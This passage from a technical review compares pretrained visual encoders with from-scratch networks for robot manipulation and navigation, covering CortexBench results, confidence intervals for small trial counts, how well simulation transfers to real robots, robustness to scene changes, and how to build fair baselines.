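Majumdar and colleagues built CortexBench to test encoders on a wider range of robots and tasks. It has 17 tasks from seven existing suites and fixes the training method for each suite, so that only the encoder changes. Five suites use behaviour cloning and two use reinforcement learning. The table compares the scores of frozen pretrained encoders with those of a network trained from scratch and a frozen encoder with random weights. The MVP and VC-1 scores are for the versions with 307 million parameters.

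| Suite (tasks) | R3M | CLIP | MVP | VC-1 | From scratch | Random frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit (2) | 73.3 | 47.3 | 53.3 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 2.7 |
| MetaWorld (5) | 96.0 | 75.5 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 49.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepMind Control (5) | 81.1 | 55.5 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 43.5 | 9.1 |
| Three-fingered robot (2) | 69.2 | 62.0 | 74.1 | 71.7 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| Object search (1) | 22.7 | 56.6 | 55.0 | 60.3 | 28.5 | 19.3 |
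| Image navigation (1) | 30.6 | 52.2 | 68.1 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 45.2 |
| Mobile picking (1) | 33.2 | 49.8 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 47.6 | 20.6 |
| Mean | 58.0 | 57.0 | 67.5 | 68.7 | 47.4 | 22.1 |

The paper's text gives the mean score for training from scratch as 49.1, but the seven scores average 47.4. VC-1 therefore beats training from scratch by 21.3 points, not the reported 19.6.

R3M and CLIP have similar mean scores, both much lower than VC-1's. But on Adroit and DeepMind Control, R3M leads the next best encoder in the table by 12 to 14 points. The last three rows, where the robot moves through a building, lower its average. On object search and image navigation, R3M does worse than a network trained from scratch.

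Which encoder ranks first depends on how the tasks are weighted. The last three suites have one task each, and each counts as much as all five MetaWorld tasks together. If every task counts equally, R3M ranks first with 73.9, ahead of VC-1 with 72.6 and MVP with 72.2. Neither weighting is more correct, since no one needs a robot for this particular mix of 17 tasks.

Some of the tasks don't distinguish between the encoders. All fifteen pretrained encoders in the study opened the MetaWorld drawer in 100% of attempts, and all scored between 74.6 and 77.5 on a task of spinning an object with a finger. The term "mean success" is also imprecise, because the scores for the three-fingered robot include credit for partial progress. Majumdar and colleagues recommend reporting the mean rank as well. This avoids combining unlike scores, but it counts a half-point lead the same as a thirty-point lead,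 and the ranks can change when another encoder is added to the comparison.

Researchers still use CortexBench, but often only part of it. *IronViT* (2026) compares frozen encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, on CortexBench's seven Adroit and MetaWorld tasks. In the 2023 results, R3M trails VC-1 by 11 points on the full benchmark but leads by 9 on those seven tasks, averaging 89.5 to VC-1's 80.4. A CortexBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers.

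### How much a few dozen trials can show

Majumdar and colleagues also tested VC-1 on two real robots. A Franka arm attempted four tasks (reaching a point, picking up a bottle, opening a drawer and pressing a toaster lever) ten times with each encoder. It succeeded in 28 of 40 trials with frozen VC-1 (70%) and 22 of 40 with frozen MVP (55%). Over 12 trials, a three-fingered robot pushed a cube 45.8% of the distance to its goal with VC-1 and 31.9% with MVP.

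A 15-point lead on the Franka arm sounds substantial, but chance alone can produce large differences in 40 trials. A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For small numbers of trials, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *p* the observed success rate, *n* the number of trials and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

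**( p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / (1 + z²/n)**

For VC-1, *p* is 0.7 and *n* is 40. The term z²/(2n) is 0.048, the part after the ± sign is 0.150, and the denominator is 1.096. The interval therefore runs from (0.748 − 0.150)/1.096 = 0.55 to (0.748 + 0.150)/1.096 = 0.82. The same steps give an interval of 0.40 to 0.69 for MVP.

| Encoder | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
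|---|---|---|---|
| VC-1 | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55 to 82% |
| MVP | 22 of 40 | 55% | 40 to 69% |

The intervals overlap widely, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to test the difference directly. VC-1's 15-point lead has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/40), or about 10.7 points, which gives an interval from 6 points in MVP's favour to 36 in VC-1's. The trials make it likely that VC-1 is better on these tasks, but they don't rule out that MVP is equal or better.

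The count of 22 successes for MVP also conflicts with the paper's breakdown by task, which lists success rates of 70, 10, 30 and 20%, or 13 successes in total. Changing the bottle task's rate from 10% to 100% would give 22, so the most likely explanation is a missing zero. If the 10% is right, MVP's interval falls to 20–48%, and VC-1 is clearly better.

R3M's lead over CLIP in the apartment holds up better. Over all 50 trials, the interval is 42 to 69% for R3M and 14 to 37% for CLIP. The comparisons on single jobs are weaker because each job had only ten trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, tabulates the Wilson intervals for ten trials. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate of 31 to 83%, and no successes with a rate of up to 28%. Putting lettuce in a pan is the only one of the five jobs for which the intervals for R3M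 and CLIP don't overlap.

Researchers who want firm conclusions about a single task need many more trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task, which narrows the confidence interval for a success rate near 50% from about 30 points on either side to 10. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% false-positive rate. Running that many trials is easy in a simulator but rarely practical on a real arm, and few of the real-robot comparisons of encoders include close to that number.

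Two methods reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. The first is a sequential test, which lets researchers check the score after every trial and stop early if one policy is clearly better, without raising the rate of false alarms. Doing this with an ordinary test would produce too many false winners, because each check adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real difference. The second method is to score partial progress instead of only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines the two, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which it took 18 trials to establish a difference with graded scores and 80 with pass-or-fail scoring.

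However, a score that gives partial credit can show that one policy is better than another without showing that either can complete the task, as the random frozen encoder's 57 on the three-fingered robot suggests.

### Whether simulation predicts the real robot

Because real trials are expensive, most comparisons of encoders are done in simulation. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, ran robots for over 110 hours to find out whether simulated results hold in the real world. They tested five frozen encoders on five tasks, and built a simulation of each task that resembled the real set-up. For the first four tasks in the table, they trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another on real demonstrations and tested it on real robots. For image navigation,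 they trained only in simulation. The table gives real-robot scores in per cent, next to each encoder's mean on CortexBench.

| Encoder | CortexBench | Push cube | Reach | Pick up bottle | Open drawer | Image navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 58 | 34 | 100 | 87 | 37 | 20 |
| CLIP | 57 | 38 | 80 | 63 | 33 | 20 |
| MVP | 68 | 46 | 90 | 50 | 27 | 50 |
| VC-1, 86 million parameters | 66 | 37 | 97 | 83 | 67 | 60 |
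| VC-1, 307 million parameters | 69 | 38 | 87 | 43 | 57 | 90 |

The smaller VC-1 model did best overall on the real robots, averaging 69% against the larger model's 63%, although the larger model leads on CortexBench. R3M again did well on tabletop arm tasks and poorly on navigation.

Silwal and colleagues then correlated simulated and real scores on the first four tasks, using one data point per encoder and task. For CortexBench the correlation was −0.475, so higher simulated scores went with lower real ones. For their own simulations it was 0.895 (the paper's introduction says 0.929). The drawer task shows why CortexBench predicted real scores so poorly, since all five encoders score 100% on its version but between 27 and 67% on the real drawer. The new simulations used the same number of demonstrations as the real tests, a similar robot and camera position, and a checkpoint fixed in advance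 instead of the best one.

The correlation of 0.895 overstates how well simulation ranks encoders. Much of it arises because reaching is easy and pushing a cube is hard, both in simulation and in reality, which doesn't help in choosing an encoder. Subtracting each task's average from the published scores leaves only the differences between encoders. The correlation then falls to about 0.6, which is still high enough to use simulation to draw up a shortlist.

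One entry in the table is doubtful too. MVP scores 46% on the real cube in the main results but 30% in two appendix tables. The discrepancy matters because it would move MVP from the best of the five encoders at pushing the cube to the worst.

The study also shows how much results can vary between training runs. Silwal and colleagues trained three policies per encoder on the bottle task, starting from different random weights, and gave each ten trials. For MVP they report 50% success with a standard error of 20 points. Only two sets of results fit those numbers: the three policies succeeded either 3, 3 and 9 times or 1, 7 and 7 times. If the three policies had been equally good, the standard error would have been about 9 points. A Wilson interval for one trained policy therefore doesn't account for the variation between training runs. Estimating that variation requires training more policies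 rather than running more trials of the same one.

A policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Silwal and colleagues' simulation-trained policies never succeeded at reaching or picking up the bottle in reality, whichever of the five frozen encoders they used. Only image navigation transferred well. After 600 million environment steps in simulated homes, the policy with the larger VC-1 reached its goal in nine of ten attempts in a real apartment it had never seen, against one in ten for a network trained from scratch. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 98%, so the gain over training from scratch is convincing, but the lead over the smaller VC-1, which succeeded six times in ten, is not. The result also depended on matching the simulated camera's field of view to the real one.

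Dasari and colleagues, who studied pretraining images, were more negative about simulation and concluded that common simulation benchmarks are not a reliable guide to real performance. They compared encoders on 13 simulated tasks from standard suites and three real ones, fine-tuning the encoders instead of freezing them. An encoder pretrained on a million frames of Ego4D had the best simulated average, 74%, but only 28% on the real arm. One pretrained on Kinetics, a collection of YouTube clips, scored 69% in simulation and 44% on the real arm, while VC-1 scored 65% and 33%.

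The real averages have standard errors of about 7 points, so the reversal between Ego4D and Kinetics could be chance. Simulation also correctly predicted the largest difference, since training from scratch came last in both settings, with 38% and 0%. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Dasari and colleagues tested standard suites, whose scenes looked little like their real tasks of stacking blocks, pouring almonds and using a toaster. Silwal and colleagues found a strong correlation only after building simulations of the tasks they cared about.

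More recent results fit this reading. Dong and colleagues found that a simulated score predicted real success across five encoders after copying two simulated tasks on a real arm, matching the camera position and using a similar table covering. They ran 100 trials per task. Liang and colleagues checked part of their simulated ranking on a real two-armed robot with three tasks. DINOv2 averaged 49.7%, DINOv3 41.0% and CLIP 17.0%, the same order as in both of their simulated suites. Three encoders can be ranked in only six ways, so this agreement is weak evidence about rankings in general. The gap between CLIP and the other two is more informative because it is large both in simulation and on the real robot.

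### Altered lighting, textures and clutter

All the results so far come from scenes much like those in the demonstrations. In use, a robot will encounter a new lamp, a different tablecloth and stray objects. People often expect a pretrained encoder to cope with such changes because it was trained on millions of varied images. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, tested this with 15 frozen encoders.

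One study used R3M's training method, with a two-layer head and ten demonstrations per task, on five Franka Kitchen and five MetaWorld tasks. It trained 60 policies per encoder, covering the ten tasks, two camera angles and three random starts. It then ran each policy, without further training, in scenes with different lighting, different surface textures, or one, three or nine household objects added as distractors.

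In the original scenes, R3M and VIP clearly beat the standard vision encoders, as Nair and colleagues' results would suggest. In the altered scenes, the best encoder built for robots ranked only seventh of 15. A small transformer trained on ImageNet photographs with DINO, the forerunner of DINOv2, beat R3M, MVP and VIP under every kind of change except distractors in MetaWorld. The first version of MVP had one of the largest drops, from 39.9% to 6.6%. Six of the seven best encoders in altered scenes were vision transformers.

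Success in the original scenes did tend to go with success in altered ones, but with exceptions as large as MVP's, nobody can rely on it. Burns and colleagues looked for a better predictor and found one in the attention maps of the transformers. In the last layer, the class token draws on some patches more than others, and in some encoders those patches trace the outline of an object, although nobody trained the encoder to do so. To measure this, they compared the highlighted area with the true outline on a standard set of labelled photographs:

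**Jaccard index = area in both / area in at least one**

An index of 1 means that the attention map matches the object exactly, and 0 means that they don't overlap. Encoders with a higher index did better in altered scenes, and this also held as the number of distractors grew. This is plausibly because features that follow object outlines change less when something else in the picture changes. For example, MVP's attention moved towards a sugar box when one was added to the scene.

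Among transformers, ImageNet accuracy and shape bias, the tendency to recognise things by shape instead of texture, both predicted robustness poorly. Burns and colleagues report a promising correlation between shape bias and robustness among ResNets, but they could measure it for only three models, far too few for the correlation to mean much. The Jaccard result rests on ten transformers, which is better but still a small sample.

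Altering images during training may explain part of the ranking. DINO and MoCo both train on images with shifted colours, blur and other distortions, whereas MVP's pretraining uses none of these. An encoder trained to give the same output when colours change should be less sensitive to a new lamp. Parisi and colleagues preferred crops to colour changes, but they tested only in unaltered scenes. Discarding colour could reduce success in those scenes and increase it under different lighting. However, the encoders differ in many other ways, and none of these studies varied only the training alterations and then changed the lighting.

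Burns and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot on picking up a screwdriver after 50 demonstrations. A policy starting from MoCo's weights succeeded in four of ten trials, and one starting from MVP's succeeded in none. With so few trials, two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 9% of the time. The test moved both the screwdriver and the light, so it can't show which change the MVP policy failed to handle. The robot tended to miss the screwdriver altogether, which suggests it had trouble locating it.

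Burns and colleagues claimed a link between how well an encoder segments images and how well a policy performs in altered scenes. Dong and colleagues found that segmentation scores correlated with policy success in only one of four simulated settings, but they tested mostly in familiar scenes. The exception was RoboCasa, which they describe as having a large shift between training and test scenes. Segmentation may well predict robustness to such shifts but not success in familiar scenes.

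The control head also affects robustness. Tsagkas and colleagues found that learned pooling helped more in altered scenes than in familiar ones, and *Attentive Feature Aggregation* reports the same benefit across 14 encoders under changes in lighting and background. The frozen features evidently still held much of the information the policy needed in the altered scenes, but averaging over all patches mixed it with information about the changes.

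A real-robot test from 2026 shows that newer encoders are still sensitive to changes in lighting and added objects. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, researchers trained policies only under normal lighting, then tested them with a bulb casting shadows over the workspace, with dimmed lights, or with a red book and a colourful toy tower placed at random spots within the robot's reach. Every encoder did worse than in the original scene. The paper's own encoder stayed about 20 to 30% ahead of the vision network from Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, and its performance fell far less than MVP's. Because the same team designed the encoder and the test, the drop across all encoders is probably a more reliable finding than the new encoder's lead.

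Many popular benchmark scores don't measure robustness. A policy that scores 98% on LIBERO could still fail when the lighting changes, because the standard benchmark has no altered scenes. For this reason, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) reports only ordinary success on LIBERO, although it tests encoders under new lighting, textures and distractors in MetaWorld.

When a study reports results in altered scenes, the success rate in those scenes is more useful than the drop from the original ones. A policy that falls from 8% to 6% has lost little but still fails 94% of the time, while one that falls from 90% to 60% may be the best available.

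### What a success rate has to state

Majumdar and colleagues and Silwal and colleagues, two groups with several members in common, both tested the larger VC-1, frozen, on picking up a bottle with a Franka arm. Majumdar and colleagues reported success in ten of ten trials, using 50 demonstrations and a bottle that always stood somewhere on a line 10 centimetres long. Silwal and colleagues reported success in 43% of trials, using 30 demonstrations and three separately trained policies. Either success rate would be misleading without these details.

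To interpret a success rate, or compare it with another, a reader needs to know:

- **What counted as success.** Silwal and colleagues counted a drawer as open once it was more than halfway out, and a stricter rule would have lowered every score.
- **What the policy learned from.** This means the number of demonstrations, their source, and how far objects moved between them.
- **How many trials and how many policies.** A count such as 28 of 40 lets anyone work out the interval. The number of separate training runs shows whether the result describes a method or one lucky policy.
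- **How the researchers chose the checkpoint.** They may have fixed it in advance or picked the one with the best test score.
- **What differed from the demonstrations.** For a claim about unseen objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of trials, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out. A hundred attempts with two new mugs are a test of two mugs.
- **How the trials were arranged.** *Physical AI* warns that trials can be correlated when they share a set-up or an operator. If one encoder runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in daylight can look like a difference between encoders, so it is better to alternate them from the same starting positions.

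## Building a from-scratch baseline strong enough to be a fair test

A 20-point gain over training from scratch means either that the frozen encoder is good or that the from-scratch policy is weak. Nair and colleagues reported a gain of that size for R3M. Their from-scratch network was a ResNet-50, the same architecture as R3M, but with random starting weights. It learned entirely from the cloning loss, on 5 to 25 demonstrations per task in Franka Kitchen and MetaWorld and 25 to 100 in Adroit. Majumdar and colleagues trained an even larger network from scratch, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters.

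Nair and colleagues kept the architecture the same, which is a sensible way to measure what pretraining adds to a ResNet-50. It doesn't show what a robot can learn without pretraining, because someone with 250 images and no pretrained encoder would have little reason to choose a network with 23 million weights, or about 90,000 per image. Such a network can bring the loss close to zero by using incidental details to identify each frame and memorising the action that went with it. A head on a frozen encoder can memorise too, but the encoder already gives similar scenes similar features, so what the head memorises probably carries over better to a new scene.

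Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus found evidence of this problem before R3M. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), they trained one reinforcement learning algorithm with five image encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. Scores on three DeepMind Control tasks tended to fall as the encoder grew. A ResNet-50 is about ten times the size of their largest encoder, and the transformer of Majumdar and colleagues is about 36 times the size.

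More data can make a large from-scratch network a stronger baseline. The from-scratch transformer came within 8 points of VC-1 on image navigation, with 500 million environment steps, but trailed it by 39 points on MetaWorld, with 25 demonstrations per task. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the gap, though, because it was still 32 points on object search, which had 77,000 demonstrations.

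The baseline's score is also uncertain in places. On DeepMind Control, Majumdar and colleagues report 43.5 in one table and 34.2 in another, which puts VC-1's lead at 23 or 33 points.

### A small network and shifted images

Hansen and colleagues posted their reply in December 2022 and published it at the ICML conference in 2023. Their network for behaviour cloning has five convolutional layers of 32 filters each. Going by the layers they list, the encoder has about 38,000 weights, some 600 times fewer than R3M. Parisi and colleagues had already used this network as their from-scratch baseline, so its size was not new. Hansen and colleagues took the random shifts from Kostrikov and colleagues, and for cloning they work like this:

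1. Take a training image of 256 by 256 pixels and add a border 12 pixels wide on every side by repeating the edge pixels. The image is now 280 by 280.
2. Pick one of the 25 × 25 = 625 positions where a 256-by-256 window fits inside it.
3. Cut out that window. The scene has moved by up to 12 pixels horizontally and vertically.
4. If the policy receives several recent frames, shift them all by the same amount, so that the shift doesn't look like motion.
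5. Keep the demonstrated action unchanged, and draw a new shift the next time this image comes up.

Over 100 epochs, the network receives each frame in about 92 different positions, so it can no longer identify a frame by exact pixel values. The robot and the object shift together in the image, so their relative positions still reliably indicate the action. If the image covers a metre of table, the largest shift moves the scene by almost 5 centimetres.

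The original version used 84-by-84-pixel images with a 4-pixel border, which is nearly the same proportion. Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*, then added a slight blur by replacing each pixel with the average of its four nearest neighbours, and found that this helped a little more.

With shifts, Kostrikov and colleagues' five encoders performed about equally well, which suggests that the shifts had prevented overfitting. However, *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) concludes that in reinforcement learning, shifts mainly counter instability early in training, when the network learns from its own unreliable estimates of future reward. In one running task, the score rose slightly when the shifts were turned off after the first 500,000 steps, but the policy made no consistent progress when trained without any shifts.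 Behaviour cloning uses fixed targets instead of such estimates, so shifts more likely help there by preventing overfitting.

### What the stronger baseline achieved

Hansen and colleagues tested 17 tasks: two with the Adroit hand, five from DeepMind Control, eight from the PixMC suite that Xiao and colleagues built for MVP, and two on a real xArm robot. They kept the earlier papers' hyperparameters and obtained the original demonstrations from Parisi and colleagues. The table gives their cloning results as success rates (%) for Adroit and the real robot, and as return out of a possible 1,000 for DeepMind Control.

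| Task | From scratch, no shifts | From scratch, with shifts | Best of PVR, MVP and R3M, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit, turn a pen | 22.0 | 74.8 | 81.3 |
| Adroit, relocate a ball | 16.9 | 51.4 | 47.5 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 648 | 661 | 699 |
| Reach a point | 261 | 657 | 615 |
| Run (cheetah) | 470 | 449 | 558 |
| Stand (walker) | 699 | 876 | 818 |
| Walk (walker) | 699 | 792 | 788 |
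| Real robot, reach | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Real robot, pick up an object | 25 | 55 | 35 |

The small network with shifts beats the best frozen encoder on five of the nine tasks. The last column takes the best of three encoders for each task, which favours the frozen encoders because nobody knows in advance which one will score highest. This makes almost no difference on Adroit, where the best scores average 64.4 and R3M alone averages 64.0.

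The shifts account for nearly all of the improvement on Adroit, but they slightly lowered the return on the cheetah task. Hansen and colleagues found them unnecessary on PixMC, where the policies learned by reinforcement learning. The improvement there came from replacing the original baseline, a small vision transformer, with a six-layer convolutional network.

Hansen and colleagues call these results "competitive", which is about as strong a claim as the numbers support. On Adroit, the reported spreads are 6.4 points for the from-scratch network and 2.8 for R3M, so although their reported averages are nearly equal, the true averages could differ by several points in either direction. The from-scratch network's 20-point lead on the real picking task rests on two policies per method with 20 trials each. Judging by the reported spread, the best frozen encoder's two policies must have succeeded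 about 20% and 50% of the time, and the from-scratch ones about 50% and 60%.

Three choices in Hansen and colleagues' cloning experiments may have favoured the from-scratch network. First, they averaged results over two Adroit camera views and found that the nearer one suited the from-scratch network better, whereas Parisi and colleagues had used only the farther one. Second, they left out joint readings, as Parisi and colleagues had done, although Nair and colleagues had designed their R3M policies to use them. Third, in the main comparison, they trained only the from-scratch network on shifted images.

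Hansen and colleagues did not repeat R3M's tests on Franka Kitchen and MetaWorld, which account for ten of its twelve tasks. Their Adroit experiments used 100 demonstrations, the most used in R3M's tests. The results cast doubt on R3M's 20-point gain as a measure of the benefit of pretraining, but they don't show how large the gain would have been on Franka Kitchen and MetaWorld against a good baseline.

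### Fewer demonstrations

To test whether frozen encoders need less task data, Hansen and colleagues cloned policies for the five DeepMind Control tasks from 10, 25 and 100 demonstrations. The from-scratch network did better with 100 demonstrations, while the frozen encoders did slightly better with 10.

All the policies, including those with frozen encoders, got much worse with fewer demonstrations. If learning to interpret images had been the main difficulty, a good pretrained encoder should have prevented most of this decline. Hansen and colleagues therefore suspect that with so little data, learning how to act is harder. But the frozen features may instead have been poor, which would also make every policy hard to learn. Training a policy on the simulator's true state with 10 demonstrations would help distinguish between these explanations.

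The pattern was even less clear on the real robot. The best frozen encoder was ahead on reaching with 10 demonstrations but behind on picking with 20.

### New colours and moving backgrounds

Hansen and colleagues also trained policies in the ordinary DeepMind Control scenes and ran them in scenes with random colours or with a video playing in the background. MVP and R3M were no more robust than the small network trained with shifts alone.

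They then trained the small network with one of two stronger alterations on top of the shifts. Colour jitter changes the image's colours at random. Random overlay blends in an unrelated picture, as *Dream to Generalize* (2025) defines it:

**altered image = (1 − α) × original image + α × random picture**

where α sets how strongly the second picture shows through. The table gives the average return of the cloned policies, scaled so that 100 is the maximum.

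| Policy | Random colours | Video background |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, shifts and colour jitter | 53.1 | 33.0 |
| From scratch, shifts and random overlay | 39.3 | 46.6 |
| Best of PVR, MVP and R3M, frozen | 37.2 | 9.2 |

Each alteration worked best on the test it resembles, so part of the gain comes from training on something close to the test. That can't explain all of it, since colour jitter also helped a great deal against video backgrounds. Random overlay also brings in outside data: *Dream to Generalize* describes a collection of 1.8 million pictures for it, more than ImageNet contains. A network trained with random overlay starts from random weights, but it is trained on far more than the robot's own images.

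Of the three frozen encoders, only PVR was pretrained with colour jitter, and it was more robust than the other two. Adding jitter later, while training just the head on a frozen encoder, did little. The head can discard colour only if the encoder represents it separately from the information the task needs.

### Training time

The table compares the from-scratch network's times with those of the fastest of the three frozen encoders.

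| Measurement | From scratch | Fastest frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| One cloning iteration, Adroit | 0.263 s | 0.003 s |
| One cloning iteration, DeepMind Control | 0.270 s | 0.006 s |
| Running a cloned policy for one episode, Adroit | 1.61 s | 2.66 s |
| Running a cloned policy for one episode, DeepMind Control | 3.81 s | 11.00 s |
| Reinforcement learning with DrQ-v2, per 1,000 frames | 10.20 s | 13.00 s |
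| Reinforcement learning with PPO, per iteration | 19.40 s | 11.90 s |

DrQ-v2 is the algorithm of Yarats and colleagues, which learns from a store of past experience. PPO learns only from recent experience.

Cloning with stored features is about 88 times faster per iteration on Adroit than training from scratch, but the from-scratch network is already quick to train. A hundred demonstrations of the pen task contain at most 10,000 frames, so 100 epochs in batches of 256 require about 3,900 iterations. These take 17 minutes from scratch and 12 seconds with stored features, not counting the time to compute the features or test the policy. The difference hardly matters for one task but becomes large for someone training hundreds of policies.

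### Shifts help pretrained encoders too

Hansen and colleagues also fine-tuned the three encoders on the Adroit demonstrations, with and without shifts. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Starting weights | Frozen | Trained on the task, no shifts | Trained on the task, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9 | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| MVP | 44.0 | 18.7 | 31.1 |
| R3M | 64.0 | 55.5 | 80.5 |
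| Random, small network | not tested | 19.4 | 63.1 |

Fine-tuning without shifts made all three encoders worse. For R3M, the problem was the training recipe, but a researcher who had tried only that recipe could have concluded that the weights should stay frozen. With shifts, fine-tuned R3M reached 80.5%, 17 points above the small network trained on the same demonstrations with the same shifts.

That result is better evidence for pretraining than any comparison with frozen R3M, because both encoders are trained on the task with shifts. But R3M also differs from the from-scratch encoder in architecture, since it is a ResNet-50. Training a ResNet-50 from random weights with shifts would separate the two effects, but Hansen and colleagues didn't include that test. MVP did worse fine-tuned than frozen, even with shifts. They suggest this may be because vision transformers are harder to train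 on little data.

They attribute the benefit of fine-tuning to a gap between real pretraining images and simulated test scenes, and the 2026 survey *Physical AI* repeats this explanation. Fine-tuning would also help if the encoder already handled simulated images well but still had to learn which details matter for turning a pen. The Adroit results fit both explanations.

### Were the tasks too simple?

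Hansen and colleagues raised the first objection to their own result. Researchers had designed most of these test suites for policies that receive the simulator's true state, so the scenes are plain and hardly vary. A tiny network can learn to find a blue ball on a table that never changes, and a pretrained encoder's ability to recognize thousands of other objects doesn't help there. Hansen and colleagues predicted that pretrained encoders would do better on more varied tasks. In 2021, Yarats and colleagues had already urged researchers to stop testing on the easiest DeepMind Control tasks, which were mostly solved.

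Researchers have been slow to replace the older simulated benchmarks. *SPARK*, a November 2026 paper on adapting pretrained encoders, still takes its simulated tests from Franka Kitchen, MetaWorld and DeepMind Control, though it adds real-world demonstrations.

Frozen encoders have not always benefited when researchers used more varied scenes. *X-IL* (2025) tested encoders on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen suite where the policy must handle new scenes and objects. Frozen CLIP did poorly on most tasks, while fine-tuned ResNets did well. The ResNets had the advantage of adapting to the task, so this is evidence against freezing CLIP, but we can learn little from it about training from scratch.

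A simulator's artificial look may matter as much as its simplicity. Dong and colleagues found that CLIP and DINOv2 underperform in MetaWorld, whose images are far from photorealistic. So a tie between a frozen encoder and a small network in simulation could understate how well the encoder would work on a real robot. Two real-world results suggest this. VC-1 beat training from scratch by a large margin in Silwal and colleagues' real apartment, and Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026) found in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning* that pretrained features helped with inserting a book on a real robot but not in simulation. The objection seems sound for real scenes, though both real tests were small.

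### Was the small network a fair comparison?

Another objection is that Hansen and colleagues changed the architecture along with the starting weights. Their network passes its whole final feature grid to the head, preserving information about where things are, while R3M pools its grid into one vector. Some of the small network's success may come from this spatial information, in which case a frozen encoder with patch features would be a stronger comparison.

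The direct way to compare pretraining with training from scratch is to train the same architecture from different initial weights. *CLASS* (2025) does this with a ResNet-18, starting from random, ImageNet or R3M weights. *Evaluating Tactile Foundation Models for End-to-End Imitation Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) gives results for both kinds of baseline. It uses an encoder pretrained on images from touch sensors, which record how a surface deforms on contact. The table gives average success over four real tasks.

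| Encoder | Success |
|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 38.8% |
| ResNet, without tactile pretraining | 44.3% |
| Same transformer, pretrained and frozen | 65.3% |
| Same transformer, pretrained and fine-tuned | 81.7% |

The frozen pretrained transformer beats the same transformer trained from scratch by 26.5 points, and beats the ResNet, the better of the two baselines, by 21 points. The choice of baseline therefore accounts for about a fifth of the apparent gain. However, touch images differ from camera images, and this encoder was pretrained on the same kind of image that the robot's sensors produce, which is rare for camera-based encoders.

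Whether pretraining helps or hurts can also depend on the architecture. Chen and colleagues found that it greatly helped a transformer but made a ResNet of the same size worse.

A small network doesn't necessarily handicap from-scratch training either. When *DreamFormer* (2026) replaced a ResNet-18 with a shallow convolutional network, the average number of instructions its robot completed in a row fell only from 2.44 to 2.32. The paper notes that this holds at its image resolution. Unlike a cloned policy, *DreamFormer*'s policy learns inside a model of its environment, so the result is only suggestive for cloning.

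### Does pretraining win with very few demonstrations?

Hansen and colleagues found that, with ten demonstrations, frozen encoders did slightly better than a small network trained from scratch. Nair and colleagues worked mostly with about that many demonstrations and argue that pretraining is essential there, but R3M's advantage over training from scratch was large because the baseline was a ResNet-50.

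None of these papers tests a small network trained with shifted images on 5 or 10 demonstrations in Franka Kitchen or MetaWorld. Those suites would be good places to look for a real advantage from pretraining, because the kitchen or the target object moves between episodes. Shifted images don't replace demonstrations of new positions, since a shift moves the whole picture and can't change the angle of a door or the distance between two objects. Pretraining on varied scenes might help with that, so an advantage with very few demonstrations is plausible, though its size is unknown.

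### A checklist for a fair baseline

Someone running or reading a comparison with training from scratch can check the following:

- The comparison includes at least two from-scratch networks, one with the pretrained encoder's architecture and one suited to the amount of task data. The first isolates the effect of the starting weights, and the second shows what a user would give up by not using pretraining.
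- The from-scratch network trains on randomly shifted images, or on some other alteration that suits the task. If the frozen encoder uses stored features, a second version should encode shifted images too, so that augmentation isn't on one side only.
- Both policies receive the same camera views, image resolution and joint readings. Hansen and colleagues' DrQ-v2 experiments enlarged 84-pixel images to 224 pixels for the frozen encoders, which fits the input size but adds no detail.
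- The researchers tuned the learning rate and training length for the from-scratch network as well. Settings that suit a small head on fixed features need not suit a whole network.
- They chose the frozen encoder before the final test. If they report the best of several encoders for each task, they should also report each one's average.
- The comparison covers more than one number of demonstrations, because the order can reverse between 10 and 100.
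- There are enough training runs. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) retested a component of the ACT policy, a latent encoder that has nothing to do with images. Three runs per version favoured keeping it. With ten, the advantage was 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −7.0 to 13.6.
- The runs use different subsets of the demonstrations as well as different random weights, since Kim and colleagues found that the choice of demonstrations often matters more.
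- The researchers ran the baseline themselves, in the same version of the simulator. *Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token* (2026) warns that scores on these suites can vary substantially with random seeds and software versions, yet it takes its own baseline scores from an earlier paper.

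## Comparing at equal data and equal compute

A strong from-scratch baseline also needs a fair budget of data and compute, which can be set in several ways. Chen and colleagues gave a frozen encoder and a from-scratch network the same demonstrations and the same number of gradient steps, and the two scored within a point of each other. But each step of the frozen policy could have taken several times less compute, and the step count leaves out the pretraining someone else had already done on its encoder. Someone with fifty demonstrations and a free pretrained encoder would therefore judge the tie differently from a researcher planning a year's computing budget.

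### Four ways to match two policies

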